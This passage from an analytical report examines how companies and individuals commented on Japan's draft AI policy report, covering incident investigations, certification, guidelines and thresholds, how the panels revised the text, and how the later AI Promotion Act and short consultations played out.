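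The association also worried that investors and the public would treat any company that did not comply as dishonest, which would make the code compulsory in practice. Comply-or-explain codes are meant to rely on some pressure of this kind. In January 2026 the code was still a draft with no legal force, and it allowed developers to keep their training data secret as long as they explained why.

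## Company objections to investigations, disclosure and certification

Most companies that commented accepted that the government should investigate serious AI incidents, but they wanted to know in advance what would count as one. The study group's draft did not define a serious incident. The group wanted investigations to cover likely as well as actual harm, and left officials to judge each case from what they had learned from earlier ones.

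### Serious incidents

According to the results document, NTT Data Group and Meta asked for definitions and examples, and NEC wanted the government to publicise them beforehand. Microsoft argued that any duty on companies to report accidents should cover only confirmed ones, not potential accidents or near misses. Yayoi did not object to an investigation power, but wanted the government to use compulsion only in cases that gravely affected people's lives, safety or property.

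Other companies raised practical problems. Bengo4.com, a legal services company, wrote that the strict duty to report personal data breaches to the privacy regulator had sometimes delayed companies' dealings with their customers. Salesforce pointed out that a firm selling an AI service may be unable to find the cause of an incident if another firm built the model. JEITA asked for a single office to receive reports, and the Business Software Alliance feared that wide disclosure of incidents would expose companies to cyberattacks.

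Many of these comments objected to a duty to report incidents, which the draft did not propose. The study group wanted the government to investigate incidents and ask for cooperation. The companies may have been thinking of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents. Objecting early was sensible, but these comments show little about what companies thought of the actual proposal.

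Microsoft's limit would also have had a drawback. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because these can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, and reports of near misses involving AI could do the same. A company could still reasonably fear having to report every strange output, but a voluntary channel for near misses would have met much of that concern.

Some commenters wanted the government to do more. An association of financial firms that use data asked for fast, wide-ranging investigations that also drew on cases from abroad. One individual wanted officials to study the harm AI had done before studying how people were using it. Another doubted that the government had anyone able to analyse the information it collected.

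### Information for the government and between companies

Amazon wanted the government to request only the minimum information it needed to deal with a specific risk. Google asked it to follow international practice instead of creating Japanese forms. JEITA and Hitachi worried about leaks, since a trade secret loses much of its value once it becomes public. SoftBank wanted rules on how recipients would store the information.

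Perhaps the best argument for limits came from an individual, who wrote that even a voluntary request is hard to refuse when it comes from the government, so officials should first have to establish a legitimate purpose and show that they need the information. This is especially relevant to a law without penalties, because a company that receives an informal request may feel obliged to comply but has no formal order to contest.

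Companies agreed less about their duties to each other. NTT Data Group wanted the law to require developers to give providers certain information, arguing that providers could not otherwise explain their services properly. But it opposed a similar duty on providers towards users. Amazon wanted the government to spell out users' responsibilities, such as testing whether a system suits their purpose. Both requests are defensible, but each would shift some of the work to others in the supply chain.

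### Certification

The study group thought that third-party certification could help people recognise safe AI. It distinguished between certifying an AI system and certifying how an organisation manages AI. The companies objected much more strongly to certifying systems.

Amazon argued that the quality of independent audits would vary widely because AI auditors did not yet have professional standards or oversight bodies, and experts were still debating many of the technical standards. Microsoft wanted to limit certification to high-risk uses and warned that the cost could keep start-ups out of the market. Bengo4.com opposed creating a certification system at all, citing past experience and the difficulty of evaluating advanced technology.

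AiCAN said that an assessor who receives detailed data might be able to identify individuals, particularly in small datasets or rare cases. Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, feared that information about how AI protects a network could help attackers even if the assessor kept it confidential.

Hitachi thought it would be extremely hard to certify the technology itself and preferred certifying management. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, already set out how an organisation should manage AI. The AI Governance Association and JIPDEC, a Japanese body that works on information management, wanted the report's introduction to mention the standard. The secretariat declined, saying the introduction was about countries and international governance.

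NAFCA wanted certification to help honest developers. SoftBank also supported certification, urged the government to move quickly, and suggested judging AI partly on whether it suited the local culture and where its data and infrastructure were located. These criteria could matter for safety, but they would also favour domestic suppliers such as SoftBank.

The Japan Association of New Economy wrote in its full submission that government-led certification schemes unique to Japan had often raised costs and kept start-ups out. But it also wanted an early debate on certification, because international schemes might develop faster than expected and leave Japanese companies behind. These positions are compatible if Japan adopts an international scheme, which Google and Salesforce also preferred.

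### Guidelines, foreign firms and thresholds

Many companies saw little need for a second national guideline. Amazon and the Business Software Alliance asked the government not to duplicate the AI Guidelines for Business. JEITA, Google, Fujitsu and Salesforce wanted any new document to stick to broad principles. The AI Governance Association pointed out that the existing guidelines covered the Hiroshima Process commitments on which the government planned to base the new document.

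This was a fair criticism, and the panels did not explain in the final report what the second guideline would add. They made it slightly more specific by adding examples of its contents, which was roughly the opposite of what these companies wanted. In November 2025 a commenter was still asking how the two documents fitted together, and the government replied that the full draft of the guideline would cover this, according to the summary of that consultation.

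Commenters agreed much more about foreign firms. SoftBank, Fujitsu, JEITA, NAFCA, the consumer advisers' association and others wanted the rules to apply to foreign and Japanese companies alike. JEITA suggested following Japan's personal information law, which already applies to some companies abroad. The study group had proposed equal treatment in the draft, and suggested contacting foreign firms through any offices they had in Japan.

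The companies disagreed about which AI models any future regulation should cover. The EU places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The study group doubted that size was a reliable guide because some smaller models were now highly capable. It left open what Japan should use instead.

NEC and the AI Governance Association shared these doubts. Salesforce considered computing power an important but insufficient factor, and expected the EU's figure to change. JEITA wanted Japan to stay consistent with other countries, including on computing power. Meta wanted the government to justify any factor that other countries did not use, because unexpected criteria could hold back AI development in Japan, including open-source AI. The panels left the passage unchanged.

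### What the panels changed

The secretariat answered the comments on certification and incidents in 15 boxes. Eleven contain the standard reply about future policy, and only one promises a revision. The seven boxes on government information gathering, the guideline and information sharing between companies all contain the standard reply.

The section on certification is word for word the same in the interim and final reports. In the section on incidents, the panels joined two sentences and corrected one phrase. NEC had pointed out that the government could not prevent the "occurrence" of an accident that had already happened, so the final report refers to preventing a recurrence.

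On most of the companies' larger requests, both versions take the same position:

| Request | Position in both versions |
|---|---|
| Define serious incidents in advance | Officials judge from past cases |
| Investigate only confirmed harm | Likely harm is also included |
| Protect trade secrets | The government should take them into account |
| Keep certification limited | Companies should mainly assess their own risks; certification may help if a useful scheme emerges |
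| Treat foreign firms equally | Yes |
| Match foreign thresholds | Undecided |

The study group had already adopted several of the companies' main positions, and had also warned against arbitrary use of government power and excessive burdens on small firms. The companies therefore needed few changes to the draft. They did not get the additions they asked for, such as a definition of a serious incident.

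One addition to the conclusion went slightly the other way. The panels wrote that the government needed to organise itself to quickly understand and respond to rapid changes in AI. The secretariat did not list this among the main revisions or mention it in any of its replies.

### Corrections, and two that do not match the replies

Organisations had more success in changing the report's wording. The panels accepted corrections from NEC and Microsoft to the report's account of international policy. At JEITA's request, they added that people expect AI to contribute to scientific discovery and support human creativity. They also clarified a footnote on a Council of Europe treaty, as the AI Governance Association and an individual had requested.

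The association also objected to an obscure phrase about democratic and responsible administration, and proposed "democracy and human rights" instead. The panels kept the phrase but added human rights, particularly privacy, after it. This was a small improvement in substance, because the passage lists principles the government should respect when it asks companies for information.

The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a public research institute, supplied a fuller account of GPAI, an international AI partnership. The panels used it almost word for word, including an unusual spelling of the Japanese word for "partnership".

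The consumer advisers' association asked for a passage on AI literacy. It wanted the government to work with schools and companies on teaching materials, and to build a platform where consumers could find current information about AI. The panels added one sentence saying that measures to improve literacy and retrain people were important for promoting the use of AI. This met the request only in part, because the association mainly wanted consumers to understand how AI works and what its risks are.

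In two cases, the final text does not match the secretariat's replies. In one, NEC pointed out that the G7 had finished discussing a reporting framework, under which companies describe how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. The secretariat promised a revision, but the final report still says that discussions are taking place.

In the other case, JEITA suggested that the report mention using AI in business as well as researching and implementing it, and received only the standard reply. Yet in three places the panels changed their slogan from the easiest country in which to research, develop and implement AI to the easiest in which to "develop and use" it. They may have had other reasons, but the new wording is close to what JEITA proposed. The replies are therefore an imperfect record of the comments' influence and could either overstate or understate it.

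### The requests and the AI Promotion Act

The Act gave companies most of what they wanted on compulsion. Neither the duty to cooperate in Article 7 nor the government's power to investigate, guide and advise companies in Article 16 carries penalties. This was milder than the position of at least one company, Yayoi, which had been willing to accept compulsion in grave cases.

Article 16 is also a little closer to Microsoft's position than the report was. It refers to cases where improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, whereas the panels had included likely harm as well. The article also covers general research into AI, so the government can still study near misses. It does not define a serious incident.

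The government also got its second guideline, under Article 13, but companies do not have to follow it. The Diet's non-binding resolution against excessive disclosure also asked the government to protect trade secrets and avoid heavy burdens when it investigates or advises companies, as a commenter noted in the November 2025 consultation.

Foreign firms have the same duty to cooperate as Japanese ones, but the government cannot impose penalties, so it has little leverage over a company with no office in Japan. SoftBank's concern about foreign firms that put profit first therefore remains.

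By June 2026, the government had proposed conducting Article 16 investigations more flexibly and continuing to review the Act as AI became more capable, according to the Japan Association of New Economy's comments on a new draft of the national AI plan. Neither the proposal nor the government's published replies to comments names a company investigated under Article 16, so they don't show how heavy the burden had been.

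The association still preferred guidelines to regulation, but it now asked the government to reduce the liability of companies that followed the guidelines, because otherwise they would have no incentive to comply. The proposal is reasonable, but it weakens the earlier case for soft law, which relied on companies following guidelines voluntarily. The penalties under discussion in November 2026 would depend on an AI's capability, so the government would also have to settle the question of thresholds, which the panels had left open.

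### Later consultations

Companies had also asked for a say in the guideline. JEITA wanted a public consultation on it, Google wanted continuing talks with industry, and the AI Governance Association asked the government to announce meetings in advance and let observers attend. The government consulted the public on the guideline twice, but gave people a week each time. In June 2026 it allowed five days for comments on the new draft of the national AI plan, from a Friday to the following Tuesday.

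| Consultation | Dates | Comments from organisations | Comments from individuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft report | 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 | 340 | 4,217 | 4,557 |
| Outline of the guideline | 21 to 27 November 2025 | 54 | 298 | 352 |
| Draft guideline | 5 to 11 December 2025 | 69 | 308 | 377 |
| New draft of the national AI plan | 19 to 23 June 2026 | 153 | 8,621 | 8,774 |

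The Japan Association of New Economy complained that a week was too short to gather industry's views, and asked for about a month. In its December 2025 comments, it added that the government had published the results of the first guideline consultation on the day it opened the second. It wanted officials to explain how the first round had changed the text. One footnote in the draft guideline was also a placeholder for a web page the government had not yet prepared, so nobody could comment on it properly.

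The government replied that it wanted to finish the guideline by the end of the year and had held two rounds to hear people as carefully as it could in the time available. This is only a partial answer, because the government had set the deadline itself. Individuals also complained, and one asked whether the government really wanted to hear from people.

According to the summary of the December round, another commenter argued that short deadlines would bias the results, because individuals who cared strongly about their rights could write quickly while AI companies needed internal approval. The totals do not clearly support this. Organisations supplied 7% of the comments on the draft report, but 15% and 18% in the two guideline rounds. Their share fell to less than 2% in June 2026, mainly because many more individuals wrote. Organisations still sent more than twice as many comments as in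 December. The figures do not measure how many companies gave up or sent less thorough comments than they would have liked.

The later summaries are also less useful for tracing influence because the government stopped naming the organisations whose comments it published. Readers can identify some of the association's comments only because the association publishes its submissions.

When the association complained again in June 2026, the government apologized and cited its timetable. It also promised more opportunities to hear from industry, including individual meetings outside the public consultations. Its published replies contain no similar offer to members of the public.
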